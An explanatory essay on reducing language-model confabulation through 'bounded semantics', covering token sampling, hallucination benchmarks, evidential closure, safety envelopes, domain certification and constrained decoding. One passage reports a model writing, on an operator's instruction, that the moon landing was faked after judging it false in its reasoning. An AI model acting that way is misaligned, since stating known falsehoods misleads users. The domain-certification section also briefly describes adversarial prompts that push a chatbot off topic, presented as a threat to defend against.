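# Bounded semantics as a way to reduce AI confabulation

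## What confabulation is and what it would mean to bound a model's semantics

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It sometimes states something false in the same fluent prose as everything else. Bounded semantics is a loose name for one family of remedies, in which designers fix in advance the set of things a system may state and build it so that it can state nothing outside that set. Developers have built many pieces of this idea, mostly under other names.

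### How a language model writes

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The surrounding software then samples one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of a few paragraphs takes several hundred of these steps. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it.

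The essay *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a text that breaks off after "I went out with my friend Mr." The next token is almost certainly a surname, but nothing in the sentence settles which one. A good model therefore spreads its probability over many surnames, with Smith near the top because it is common. The software then draws one. In the finished text, that surname looks as definite as one for which the model had ample evidence, because the text doesn't show the probabilities.

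Operators can make the draw less random by dividing all the scores by a small number, the "temperature", which concentrates the probability on the leading tokens. As the temperature approaches zero, the software ends up always taking the most probable token. The friend's name would still be a guess, but it would be Mr. Smith every time.

No step in this loop checks the sentence against the world, so facts affect the output only through the scores. A model trained on a lot of text in which "Paris" follows "the capital of France is" will give "Paris" a high score there. When there was little relevant training text, the formula still produces probabilities and the model still draws a token. "I don't know" is just another sequence of tokens it could produce. Training largely determines how often it does so, and a later section covers the mathematical reasons why training tends to favour an answer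 instead.

### Hallucination, confabulation or guessing

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. A confabulation is a hallucination in which the model fills a gap in its knowledge with invented detail.

In a well-known case from July 2025, the consultancy Deloitte submitted a A$440,000 report to the Australian government. In October it emerged that the report cited academic sources that do not exist and included a fake quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte submitted a corrected version and agreed to a partial refund. Such inventions are typical, since a model that lacks the right reference can still fill the slots for author, title and year with something of the right type.

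Other false outputs have different causes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the company's own tests before release. One test measures whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. When an operator's instructions called for it, Mythos 5.1 sometimes wrote that the moon landing was faked, although it had identified the claim as false in its reasoning text. This was not confabulation, because the model was not making up for missing knowledge. The card also measures "input hallucination", which covers misreporting a file, a tool's output or an earlier message. In these cases, the model already had the right information. The distinction matters for any remedy because a list of permitted facts would affect invented references and misread files differently.

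The terminology is disputed. In psychiatry, confabulation is the production of a false memory without any intention to deceive. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, give reasons why the term has gained ground over "hallucination". A hallucination is a false perception, so using the word for a language model's errors suggests that the model has senses or even consciousness. "Confabulation" avoids that suggestion and is more considerate towards people with mental illness. It also describes ordinary behaviour, since healthy people fill in details of their memories without meaning to mislead. The paper concedes that both terms are human analogies and that researchers often use them interchangeably.

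Sui and colleagues go further and defend the behaviour. They claim that confabulation comes from the same tendency that makes a model's text coherent, a pull towards telling a complete story. To test this, they used a classifier to rate, from 0 to 1, how much the replies in three dialogue collections resemble a narrative. Hallucinated replies scored higher on average than truthful ones in all three: 0.620 against 0.518 in FaithDial, 0.658 against 0.561 in BEGIN, and 0.655 against 0.638 in HaluEval. The HaluEval result matters most because only that collection consists of hallucinations from ChatGPT, but its gap is the smallest, at 0.017. People wrote the original FaithDial replies, and BEGIN mixes human replies with those of older systems such as GPT-2. Still, if the connection is real, suppressing all invention could also make a model's text less coherent.

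*Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* rejects medical terms for confabulation and calls it guessing. A pupil who does not know the answer to a multiple-choice question guesses anyway, because a guess may earn a point and a blank cannot. Few pupils would invent a historian to cite in an essay on the cotton gin, because the embarrassment would outweigh the tiny chance of a mark. According to *Shameless Guesses*, a model in training has the same incentive to guess but no embarrassment to deter it. It also says that researchers who look inside a model while it hallucinates find activity associated with deception, which would mean that the model in some sense represents the guess as a guess.

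Anthropic's 2025 research on Claude's internals suggests a less deliberate mechanism. A circuit leads the model to decline questions by default, but switches off when there are signs that the model has enough information to answer. Sometimes a familiar name switches it off when the model has little other information, and the model invents an answer. This looks more like a failure to detect missing information than a guess. The two accounts may well describe different cases. Which one applies matters less for designing a bound than for training, because a limit on the output works the same way whatever caused the error.

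### How often models are wrong without sources

The most direct measurements come from closed-book tests, in which a model has no search engine or documents and must answer from what it retains of its training. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating, Cameron and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of this kind, with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields that include law, health, business and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, and declining to answer neither adds nor subtracts points. The benchmark's publisher, the testing firm Artificial Analysis, chose this rule because counting only correct answers encourages guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that at launch even the leading models scored only slightly above zero, which means they gave barely more correct answers than incorrect ones.

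The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", and it is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition, defines it as incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct, which means the incorrect answers, the partial answers and the questions the model did not attempt. Questions that the model got right do not enter the calculation at all. The rate therefore describes what a model does when it lacks the answer. It does not give the share of its answers that are false, and the two can lie far apart:

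| Model | Correct | Incorrect, out of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (November 2025) | 39% | about 39% | 64% |
| GPT-5, high effort (November 2025) | 39% | about 49% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort (current edition) | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |

The approximate figures come from the rounded scores. Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, answered 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% incorrectly. Of the 21 questions in every hundred that it didn't answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to about 12.

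Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current board on both accuracy and net score. It gives less than a third as many wrong answers as Grok 4 did a year earlier, almost entirely because it has the right answer more often. When it does not have the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time. The comparison is rough and understates the progress, because the current edition dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores.

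Some models have much lower hallucination rates. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon both have rates of 4%. The next lowest on the board, at 8%, is LFM3-1.7B, a model that is tiny by current standards, with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), judging by its name. A small model can get a low rate by often declining to answer, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. A low rate is therefore good only if the model also gives a decent number of correct answers.

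Anthropic ran the public part of the question set on Claude Mythos 5.1 and reported a net score of 0.57, on a scale where 1 would mean that every answer was correct. This was slightly below the older Mythos 5, though within the margin of error. Behind the nearly equal scores lay a change in behaviour: the newer model declined less often and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Yet in Anthropic's audit of simulated conversations the same model misreported its inputs significantly less than its predecessors. So whether Mythos 5.1 hallucinates more or less than Mythos 5 depends on which kind of hallucination one counts. (The card dates from September 2026, before the current edition of the benchmark, and its score does not belong in the table above.)

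A blogger's *GPT-6 Astra Review* reports that the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but doesn't explain what the percentage counts. The 4.2% may be a share of all answers, of all claims, or of something else, so it would be a mistake to compare it with Gemini's 4%. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complain that the model's system card does not always explain its evaluations properly.

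These numbers do not measure the error rate users see in ordinary conversation, because the AA-Omniscience questions are deliberately hard and many products let the model search. The benchmark also does not separate confabulation from other errors. It marks an answer "incorrect" whether the model repeated a common misconception from its training text or made up a name.

### A limit on what a system can state

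Bounded semantics is not an established method, and the phrase has no standard definition in AI research. A workable definition is enforcing a bound, meaning a set of allowed statements fixed before the system answers, on what its outputs mean and not only on their format. For example, a rule that every reference must match an entry in a particular library catalogue restricts what the references can refer to. If the rule required only an author, a title and a year, it would restrict just the format, and an invented reference could easily satisfy it.

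In program verification, "bounded semantics" has an unrelated technical meaning. Engineers often check a rule about a program's behaviour over only the first k steps of a run, and the rule's bounded semantics defines what it means for the rule to hold on a run of that length.

The intuition behind the AI sense is that training makes a false statement less likely, while structure could make it impossible to produce. Suppose that training has brought the rate of invented references down to one in 10,000 answers. A service that gives a million answers a day will then put out about a hundred of them daily. More training can lower the number again, but it will not reach zero by this route, because the softmax formula gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, and so every false sentence keeps some probability too. (Many systems do cut off the least likely tokens before the draw.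 They cut by probability and not by meaning, so an unlikely truth disappears as readily as an unlikely falsehood.)

Now suppose the system can only output references from the catalogue. The probability of a reference outside it is exactly zero, even if the model is poor, the question is untested, or the user is trying to provoke an error. An online form that offers a menu of countries instead of a blank field works the same way. A careless user may pick the wrong country but cannot enter one that does not exist. The argument extends to false statements in general only if someone can draw the bound to exclude them, and how far that is possible depends on the domain.

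A bound can act on the input, on each token, or on the finished text.

On the input side, the system controls what reaches the model. It may reject questions outside its subject, which is a strict limit because the model never receives them. It may also supply a fixed set of documents and instruct the model to answer from them. This limit is looser because the documents change the token probabilities, often a great deal, but leave every token available. The model can still write a reference that none of the documents contains.

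After the model scores the possible next tokens, the system sets the probability of any forbidden token to zero before one is sampled. Once the model has begun a reference, it can choose only tokens that continue an entry in the catalogue, so it can't produce an invented title that someone would have to catch later. However, the software must judge each token from an unfinished sentence, and many questions about meaning can't be answered until the sentence is complete.

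After the model finishes writing, a separate program looks up every reference, or searches the court judgment for the quoted words, and holds back whatever fails. Because the program checks complete statements, it can apply richer rules. The system also needs a way to handle failures, which can be to ask the model to try again, delete the sentence, or decline to answer. The bound holds only if all text must pass the checker before it reaches the reader.

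## What a bound on meaning has to specify

A library catalogue is easy to use as a bound because software can compare a reference with the entries character by character. Most claims are harder to bound, because people can word the same claim in many ways and a claim may follow from the permitted ones without appearing among them. A bound on what a system states, and not only on which names it uses, therefore has to specify when two wordings count as the same claim and whether claims that follow from the permitted ones are also permitted.

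Take a clinic whose chatbot tells patients which doctors are in. The clinic keeps this table:

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Lee | in | | in | in | |
| Dr Okafor | in | in | in | | in |
| Dr Brandt | | in | in | in | |
| Dr Silva | in | in | | in | in |

Four doctors and five days make 20 pairs, and the clinic has marked 14 of them. If the chatbot can only produce sentences of the form "Dr [name] is in on [day]", with a name and a day from the table, it can make 20 statements. This grammar excludes statements about a Dr Patel or a Sunday, but it allows six about unmarked pairs, such as "Dr Lee is in on Tuesday". A bound that also requires the pair to be marked allows only the other 14.

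### The parts of a bound

The 14 marks are the clinic's set of admissible claims. In a larger system, the set might be a database, a folder of approved documents or the rules of a programming language. Nobody has to list every item in the set, as long as some procedure determines what belongs to it. Whoever chooses the set also decides which sources have authority, in this case the table rather than the receptionist's memory.

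A table holds claims, but a model writes sentences, so the designer needs a map from sentences to the claims they express. Even a simple sentence like "Dr Lee is in on Thursday" is ambiguous if the clinic hires a second Dr Lee or a patient asks about a Thursday next month. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) treats this map as a separate step. In its formal account, a person reads the model's output as a set of propositions, which may contain several even for one string. The model hallucinates if any of them lies outside the set that a well-informed person could draw from reliable content.

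Questions can be ambiguous too. People in different situations might type the same prompt, and Floridi and colleagues count an answer as safe only if it holds in all of those situations. This can leave very few safe answers. If the clinic had two Dr Lees and only one of them worked on Thursdays, neither "yes" nor "no" would be a safe answer to whether Dr Lee works on Thursdays.

The designer also has to choose a rule for what follows from the set. The strictest rule accepts only the stored wording. A paraphrase rule also accepts "Thursday is one of Dr Lee's days". An entailment rule accepts anything that must be true if the table is, such as "Dr Lee and Dr Silva are both in on Thursday". Entailment makes the bound much larger, because joining entries with "and" alone turns 14 facts into 16,383 different statements.

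The rule must also specify what a blank cell means, because the table alone doesn't show this. If a blank means "not in", the table entails that Dr Lee is away on Tuesday, and a chatbot with a slightly larger grammar could say so. If a blank means only that nobody has filled in the cell, the table supports no answer about Tuesday.

Next, software must be able to apply the rule. For 14 fixed sentences a lookup is enough, but some rules have no complete test. For a model that can produce any finite string, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine, for every string, whether the policy forbids it. Truth in arithmetic is not decidable, and neither is what an arbitrary program will do when it runs.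 Under an undecidable policy, a checker that lets nothing forbidden through must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The theorem doesn't establish how often this would happen in practice, and exact tests can still exist when the possible outputs are limited, as they are at the clinic.

Finally, a bound must permit some way to abstain. Suppose the chatbot can output only the 14 supported statements, and a patient asks whether Dr Lee is in on Tuesday. None of the statements is about that, but the chatbot has to output one of them. Adding "I can't confirm that from the table" to the permitted outputs solves the problem, but a chatbot that gave this reply to every question would never break the bound. A system that always abstains also satisfies all three formal versions below.

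### Evidential closure

In *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, Bouyamourn (2023) proposes requiring every output to be synonymous with a claim for which the model has evidence. He calls this condition evidential closure.

His definition of synonymy comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who identified the meaning of a sentence with the circumstances in which it is true. Two sentences are synonymous if no possible circumstances make one true and the other false. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is France's tallest building" is synonymous with its double negative. All synonyms of a true sentence are also true, so a system can use wordings that nobody has stored without adding risk of error.

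Ordinary training does not impose this condition. Bouyamourn compares two possible worlds that differ in some fact but contain the same training text and the same prompt. The model computes the same probabilities in both, so it may produce a sentence that is true in one world just as readily in the other, where it is false. Training only on true sentences does not prevent this, because a new sentence can resemble the true ones without being synonymous with any of them, as "Dr Lee is in on Tuesday" does with 14 true sentences. Such a model can therefore always state a falsehood, though the argument does not show that it often will.

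The remedy is to multiply the model's probability for a sentence s by an indicator:

f(s | C, P) · 1[s ∈ E]

C is the training text, P is the prompt, and E is the evidence set together with all its paraphrases. The indicator is one if the sentence belongs to E and zero otherwise. Bouyamourn turns this into a procedure called Learn-Babble-Prune. The system first collects verified sentences, for example from an online encyclopedia, and learns which other sentences paraphrase them. A language model then writes a candidate answer. If the candidate is in E, the system prints it. Otherwise it prints "I don't know."

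Applied strictly, this rule excludes many harmless sentences. "Dr Lee works at least one day this week" follows from the clinic's table, but it is not synonymous with any single entry. "Dr Lee and Dr Silva are both in on Thursday" is excluded for the same reason. In places Bouyamourn describes faithful output more loosely, as whatever the evidence entails, which would allow both sentences, but the procedure tests for paraphrase. He assumes that each sentence states one fact and leaves compound statements to later work. He also assumes that every sentence is unambiguous, which sets aside the problem of mapping sentences to claims.

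The guarantee depends on the paraphrase test. The proof assumes that the learned paraphrases converge on true synonymy, but a test based on sentence similarity might well match a sentence about Dr Lee's Tuesday with one about Dr Lee's Thursday. No experiments show how large this problem is. Bouyamourn presents the work as mainly conceptual and expects the generate-and-reject procedure to be inefficient. He also identifies a more basic limitation, which is that the system can output only what someone has verified, and this may be far less than the model learned in training.

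### The safety envelope

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, sets a wider bound, one that includes the results of reasoning. (The impossibility theorem of the title concerns how a model combines its internal sources of knowledge, and a later section covers it.)

His construction starts from a baseline B, which consists of the content of the user's query and a body of evidence that someone outside the model has authorised. An operator R stands for one round of authorised reasoning: it takes a set of claims and returns the same set plus whatever that round adds. Repeating it gives a growing chain:

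B ⊆ R(B) ⊆ R(R(B)) ⊆ …

The union of all these sets, B*, is the safety envelope. A response is safe if every claim in it lies inside B*. At the clinic, one round of reasoning might add that Dr Lee and Dr Silva are both in on Thursday, and another that a patient who needs to see both should come that day. If no chain of authorised steps leads to a claim, the claim is outside the envelope, even if it is true.

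Karpowicz proves that a program can carry out this check if the response makes finitely many claims and an algorithm can decide whether any given claim belongs to B*. The check uses only the response and the envelope, so it doesn't test whether claims are true. Karpowicz gives two examples where support and truth differ. In the first, a model is asked for the capital of Australia and has documents about the country's population and largest cities but nothing about its government. It answers "Canberra" from memory, which is true but unsupported. In the second, an authorised document states that water boils at 100°C at every altitude. A model that repeats this figure for the summit of Everest is fully supported but wrong by about 30 degrees.

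The construction includes the query in the baseline. Suppose a patient writes "Since Dr Lee is in on Tuesday, can I come at nine?" when Dr Lee is away that day. The false premise is part of the query's content, so a literal reading of the construction allows the chatbot to repeat it. The proof works for any evidence set, so a designer can leave the query out.

Reasoning must also be monotone, meaning that a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. Treating blank cells as absences breaks this condition. The system concludes from the blank on Tuesday that Dr Lee is away, and has to withdraw that conclusion if someone adds a mark. Karpowicz notes that reasoning of this kind would need a more complex formulation. It is easier for the clinic to write "not in" in the six blank cells, so that each absence is a recorded fact.

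### Domain certification

In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) built a system for a narrower task. They imagine a user who adds strings of odd characters to a request until a health chatbot explains how to commit tax fraud. They aim to set a mathematical limit on the probability of such answers that holds whatever the user types.

Emde and colleagues divide the possible responses into a target domain, a set F of forbidden responses outside it, and a harmless remainder such as gibberish. A system has a domain certificate at level ε if, for every prompt x and every response y in F, the probability of y given x is at most ε. The limit applies to each forbidden response separately. If ε is one in a billion and F contains a thousand responses, the chance of getting one of them could be as high as one in a million. A limit on the total probability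 of F would be more useful, but F contains far too many responses to add up their probabilities. They therefore limit the probability of the most likely response in F, which they estimate from a finite collection of off-topic texts.

Their method, VALID, uses two models. A capable general model L writes a candidate answer. A small guide model G, trained only on text from the domain, computes how probable that answer is without seeing the prompt. The system accepts a candidate y of N tokens if

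log₂( L(y | x) / G(y) ) ≤ kN

where k is a threshold that the designer sets. If the candidate fails, the system discards it and tries again, up to T times, and then prints "Abstained". Any accepted answer satisfies L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y), and the system has at most T chances to produce it. The finished system M therefore obeys

M(y | x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

The prompt x does not appear on the right-hand side. A hostile user may find a prompt that makes L very likely to give a forbidden answer, but no prompt can change G(y).

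Suppose L assigns each token of an answer a probability of 0.1, while G assigns 0.05 per token if the answer is on topic and 0.01 if it is off topic. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio of L to G is then 1 per token for the on-topic answer and about 3.3 for the off-topic one, so a threshold of k = 2 accepts the first and rejects the second. With a single try, the probability of returning a given off-topic answer of 20 tokens is at most 2^40 × 0.01^20, or about 10^−28, under any prompt.

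Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. They set the threshold so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts. In all three settings, 95% of the off-topic texts then had a limit below 10^−10.

The medical system paired Llama-3-8B, an open model from 2024, with a guide model of 184 million parameters. Without the filter, Llama scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. With a certificate at 10^−5 the score was 66.7%, and at 10^−10 it was 47.7%. A question counted as correct only if the model chose the right option and the filter accepted the correct written answer, so the whole loss comes from the filter. At 10^−10, the filter rejected the correct written answer for about a third of the questions the model got right.

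The certificate excludes only a change of subject. G isn't given the prompt, so it can't be used to check whether an answer fits the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that correctly replies "Once a year" when someone asks how often a tax report is due. The same reply may pass the filter when someone asks how often to shower. They also warn that a small guide model may fail to distinguish a sentence from its opposite. A guide trained on the clinic's messages would probably rate "Tuesday" about as likely as "Thursday" in a sentence about Dr Lee. The clinic's chatbot would then be very unlikely to give tax advice but could still be wrong about the doctors.

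*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to measure a model against a stricter test. The program takes one prompt and any fixed test that software can run on a finished response. It explores the model's possible continuations as a branching tree, most probable first, and tracks how much of the total probability has passed or failed the test. If responses with a combined probability of 0.90 have passed so far and responses with a combined probability of 0.04 have failed, the true pass rate lies between 0.90 and 0.96, and more exploration narrows that range.

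The test here could be the clinic's table. But BEAVER only takes measurements and doesn't block anything. Each measurement covers a single prompt, whereas VALID's limit holds for every prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues tried BEAVER on leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic language, not on factual accuracy. They point out that the guarantee is always relative to the chosen test.

### Representing claims and knowing which are true

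Evidential closure and the safety envelope both require that someone has already put the claims into a form that software can check. *Language Without Propositions* (*Philosophies*, 2026) argues that a language model alone has no claims in that form. The article separates two problems.

The truth representation problem is that models represent meaning at the level of tokens, but only whole sentences or propositions can be true or false. The truth source problem is that the material a model receives, including training text, prompts and search results, mixes true and false statements without reliably marking which are which. Solving one problem would not solve the other. A model that had seen only true sentences could still recombine their parts into a false one, and a perfect format for storing propositions would be useless without true propositions to store. The article attributes confabulation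 to the representation problem.

The working definition treats a proposition as a separate unit with a definite value, which can be true, false or some probability of being true. It must be possible to find and change each proposition independently of the others. Each must also be linked to a verifiable state of affairs or to a good stand-in, such as a curated knowledge base. The clinic's table meets the independence requirement, because changing one cell leaves the other 19 as they were. Current models do badly on it. *Language Without Propositions* cites an experiment in which, after researchers corrected a model's answer about the capital of Namibia to Windhoek, the model became less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia.

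The article calls for such units inside the model and does not accept entries in an external database as a substitute. It is disputed whether today's designs could be developed to represent propositions internally; the philosopher David Chalmers thinks they could. A bound does not need them to, because it keeps the claims in a table outside the model and checks the output against them. This addresses the representation problem for whatever the table covers, but whoever maintains the table still has to deal with the source problem.

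### Valid, supported, true and responsive

Suppose that Dr Silva has stopped working on Fridays and Dr Brandt has started working on Mondays, but the table shows neither change. The chatbot's answers can now be right or wrong in four separate ways. An answer is valid if it obeys the rules, which here are the grammar of names and days. It is supported if it follows from the table, true if it matches the world, and responsive if it answers the question.

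| Question | Answer | Valid | Supported | True | Responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Dr Lee in on Tuesday? | Dr Lee is in on Tuesday. | yes | no | no | yes |
| Is Dr Lee in on Tuesday? | Dr Lee is in on Thursday. | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Is Dr Lee in on Tuesday? | Dr Lee is not in on Tuesday. | no | only if blanks mean "not in" | yes | yes |
| Is Dr Silva in on Friday? | Dr Silva is in on Friday. | yes | yes | no | yes |
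| Is Dr Brandt in on Monday? | Dr Brandt is in on Monday. | yes | no | yes | yes |

A bound to the 14 marks blocks the false statement about Dr Lee's Tuesday. It also blocks the true one about Dr Brandt's Monday, because the check cannot distinguish correct guesses from incorrect ones. The false statement about Dr Silva passes, and the chatbot can give it to every patient who asks about her Fridays. A better model would not help, since the error is in the table, but the clinic can correct all future answers by changing one cell.

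The bound limits what the chatbot states, but not what a reader infers from it. The reply about Thursday passes every check on its content, and the patient may correctly conclude from it that Dr Lee is away on Tuesday. But if the patient had asked about Monday and received the same reply, they would naturally conclude that Dr Lee is away on Monday, which is false.

The clinic could prevent this by making the bound depend on the question. Software would first extract the doctor and the day, then permit only the matching entry or an abstention. The answer's accuracy would depend on that extraction, because if the software picked the wrong doctor, it would permit a correct timetable entry for someone else. The language model would do little beyond understanding the question, so the clinic would in effect have built a database lookup that accepts ordinary English. This is probably the right design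 for a timetable. It would not suit a patient choosing between two treatments, because no single table entry contains the answer.

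## Blocking disallowed tokens during generation

The clinic can enforce its timetable as the chatbot writes. At each step, software blocks every token that would take the sentence outside the permitted set, and the model chooses among the rest. Engineers call this constrained decoding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon offer versions of it, mainly so other programs can read a model's output without errors.

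### How the mask works

Before the model starts, software compiles the permitted sentences into an automaton, which is a set of states connected by arrows, each labelled with a character. As the model writes, the software follows the matching arrows, so the current state captures everything in the text so far that affects what may come next. The clinic's automaton reaches one state after "Dr Lee is in on" and another after "Dr Okafor is in on", so it can allow Tuesday for Dr Okafor but not for Dr Lee. Some states are "accepting", meaning a text that ends there is complete.

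At most steps the sentence is unfinished, so the software has to check whether a token leaves text that can still become a permitted sentence. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) defines a token as valid if it leads to a "live" state, one from which some path leads to an accepting state. "Dr L" is live because the model can still complete it as "Dr Lee is in on Thursday", while "Dr P" is dead because no permitted sentence starts that way.

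The resulting list is the mask. It has an entry m_i for each token, which is 1 if the token is valid and 0 if it isn't. The software multiplies the model's probabilities by the mask and rescales what remains so that it adds up to one:

p̃_i = m_i p_i / Σ_j m_j p_j

Many programs get the same result by setting the scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity before applying softmax, since exp(−∞) is zero.

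Suppose the chatbot has written "Dr Lee is in on", and the model gives a probability of 0.5 to "Tuesday", 0.3 to "Monday" and 0.2 to "Thursday". The table has no mark for Dr Lee on Tuesday, so the mask removes "Tuesday". The other two probabilities add up to 0.5, and dividing each by 0.5 gives 0.6 for Monday and 0.4 for Thursday. The software draws one of these days, adds it to the text, moves the automaton to its new state and computes the next mask. The mask allows the token that ends the answer only when the automaton is in an accepting state.

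The divisor, here 0.5, is the feasible mass: the probability that the model gave to allowed continuations before the mask. The rescaled numbers do not show how large it was. If the model had given 0.998 to Tuesday, 0.0012 to Monday and 0.0008 to Thursday, the result would again be 0.6 and 0.4, even though almost all the probability had been on a forbidden answer. A patient reading the finished sentence could not tell the two cases apart. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, suggest comparing the masked and unmasked scores as a way to evaluate models.

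### Tokens that cross the boundaries of a grammar

Building the mask can be slow. A vocabulary may have 128,000 tokens, and a naive program tests all of them at every step. Willard and Louf's software library, Outlines, avoids this by building an index in advance that lists the valid tokens for each state of the automaton. During generation, it only has to look up the list for the current state.

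Their example is a pattern for decimal numbers, with a toy vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, every token except "A" can begin a number. If the model generates ".2", the automaton moves to a state where the decimal point has already appeared, and only "42" and "1" are allowed. If it generates "1" instead, a decimal point can still follow, so only "A" stays blocked.

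Programming languages are harder. People write grammars in characters while models produce tokens, and the two do not correspond one-to-one (*SGLang*, 2023). Willard and Louf illustrate the problem with a line of Python, "def foo(): pass", which defines a function called "foo". After "def f", an ordinary parser would take "f" for the whole name because it expects complete text. The next token might be "oo(", which finishes the name and adds the opening bracket. A program that matched each token against a single symbol of the grammar would wrongly block this token.

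Outlines handles this by tracking how much of an unfinished symbol the model has written and which symbols the grammar allows next. After "de", for example, it keeps open both the keyword "def" and a longer name such as "default". Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) object in *XGrammar* that Outlines considers only the most recent symbol when it uses its stored results, which can lead to wrong decisions when a token spans several symbols.

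Nesting adds another difficulty. In JSON, a common text format for exchanging data between programs, lists can contain other lists to any depth, and every opening bracket needs a closing one. An automaton with a finite number of states can't track unlimited depth. A pushdown automaton can, because it adds a stack, which records the grammar rules that the text has entered but not completed. But the stack can have infinitely many possible contents, so a program can't compute a mask for each one in advance.

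XGrammar, the program that Dong and colleagues built, reads text byte by byte, so a token can begin or end anywhere, even partway through a character that takes several bytes. For most tokens, validity depends only on the position within the current rule, and XGrammar computes these cases in advance. It needs to examine the whole stack only for tokens that run past the end of the current rule, as "oo(" runs past the end of the function's name. With a JSON grammar and the vocabulary of the language model Llama 3.1, there were 1,134 such tokens out of about 128,000. Dong and colleagues cut the number to 120 by working out beforehand what text could follow each rule.

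Together with other optimisations, this reduced the time to compute a mask from 66 milliseconds per token to 0.018. The main processor also computes the mask while the graphics chip computes the model's scores. In one test, the smallest Llama 3.1 model took 6.2 milliseconds per token without a mask and 6.3 with one, so there is now little reason to avoid masking on grounds of speed.

The newest systems switch masks on and off within a single answer. They are built for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling other programs. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets a model write freely until it produces a marker that opens a call to, for example, a weather service. A mask then enforces the format of that service's inputs until the call is complete. Each request may offer a different selection from hundreds of services, so preparing every mask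 in advance would take too long. The software computes many masks only when they are needed, simplifies rules that allow long repetitions, and reuses masks for parts that grammars share. In tests, the complete system needed about 10 milliseconds of preparation, while the original XGrammar needed more than a second.

That design suits agents, but it would only weakly bound what a system states, because no mask applies to the prose between the calls and the model can confabulate there as easily as before.

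### What commercial services promise

Developers using the commercial services supply a schema, a formal description of the fields and value types that an output must have. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a version of GPT-4o trained to understand complicated schemas followed them in 93% of the company's test cases, and in 100% when a mask was added.

AI providers make broad promises about schema compliance. OpenAI's current documentation, *Structured Outputs*, states that responses will always follow the schema, with no missing fields and no invented options where the schema gives a fixed list. Google's *Structured outputs* promises predictable results that adhere to the schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), published when the company opened its structured outputs service to the public in November 2025, also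 said "always", but its current documentation, *Structured outputs*, guarantees compliance "in most cases".

One exception is a refusal on safety grounds, which overrides the schema. Another is an answer cut off at its length limit, since a mask ensures that a valid ending exists but not that the model reaches it in time. OpenAI describes an extreme case in JSON mode, which enforces JSON but no particular schema. Unless the prompt also asks for JSON, the model may produce blank space until it reaches the limit. The mask can allow every token of this empty output because JSON permits blank space between elements.

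Anthropic also does not guarantee that capitalisation in the output will match the fixed list. If the list contains "Conversation topic 3", the output may contain "Conversation Topic 3", and the service returns no error. The company advises developers to ignore capitalisation when they compare values.

The mask does not enforce every rule in a schema. Anthropic's service does not enforce minimum or maximum values for numbers or limits on the length of a text, and according to AWS, neither does Amazon's. If a developer requires a number of at least 100, most of Anthropic's software libraries remove that rule from the schema and add it to the field's description as a hint. Some of these libraries then check the finished response against the original rule. OpenAI's mask enforces numerical limits, except in models that customers have trained further. But OpenAI limits a schema to 1,000 fixed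 options in total, which is far too few for most library catalogues.

Anthropic's JSON service also cannot be used with its citation feature, which has to insert citations between passages of text. A request for both returns an error, so developers who want a citation for each value need another method.

For confabulation, the most relevant warning comes from OpenAI: the model will try to follow the schema even when the input has nothing to do with it, and it may hallucinate as a result. Suppose a developer wants to extract tasks and due dates from the notes of a meeting. OpenAI requires the output to contain every field in the schema, but a field can accept "null", an explicit blank. In OpenAI's own example of this task, the due date may be null. If the developer forgets that option and permits only a date, the mask blocks every honest answer for a task that has none, and the model has to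 make one up. In that situation the mask causes the confabulation. (A later section covers how often restrictions of this kind stop models from declining.)

### Zero probability and very small probability

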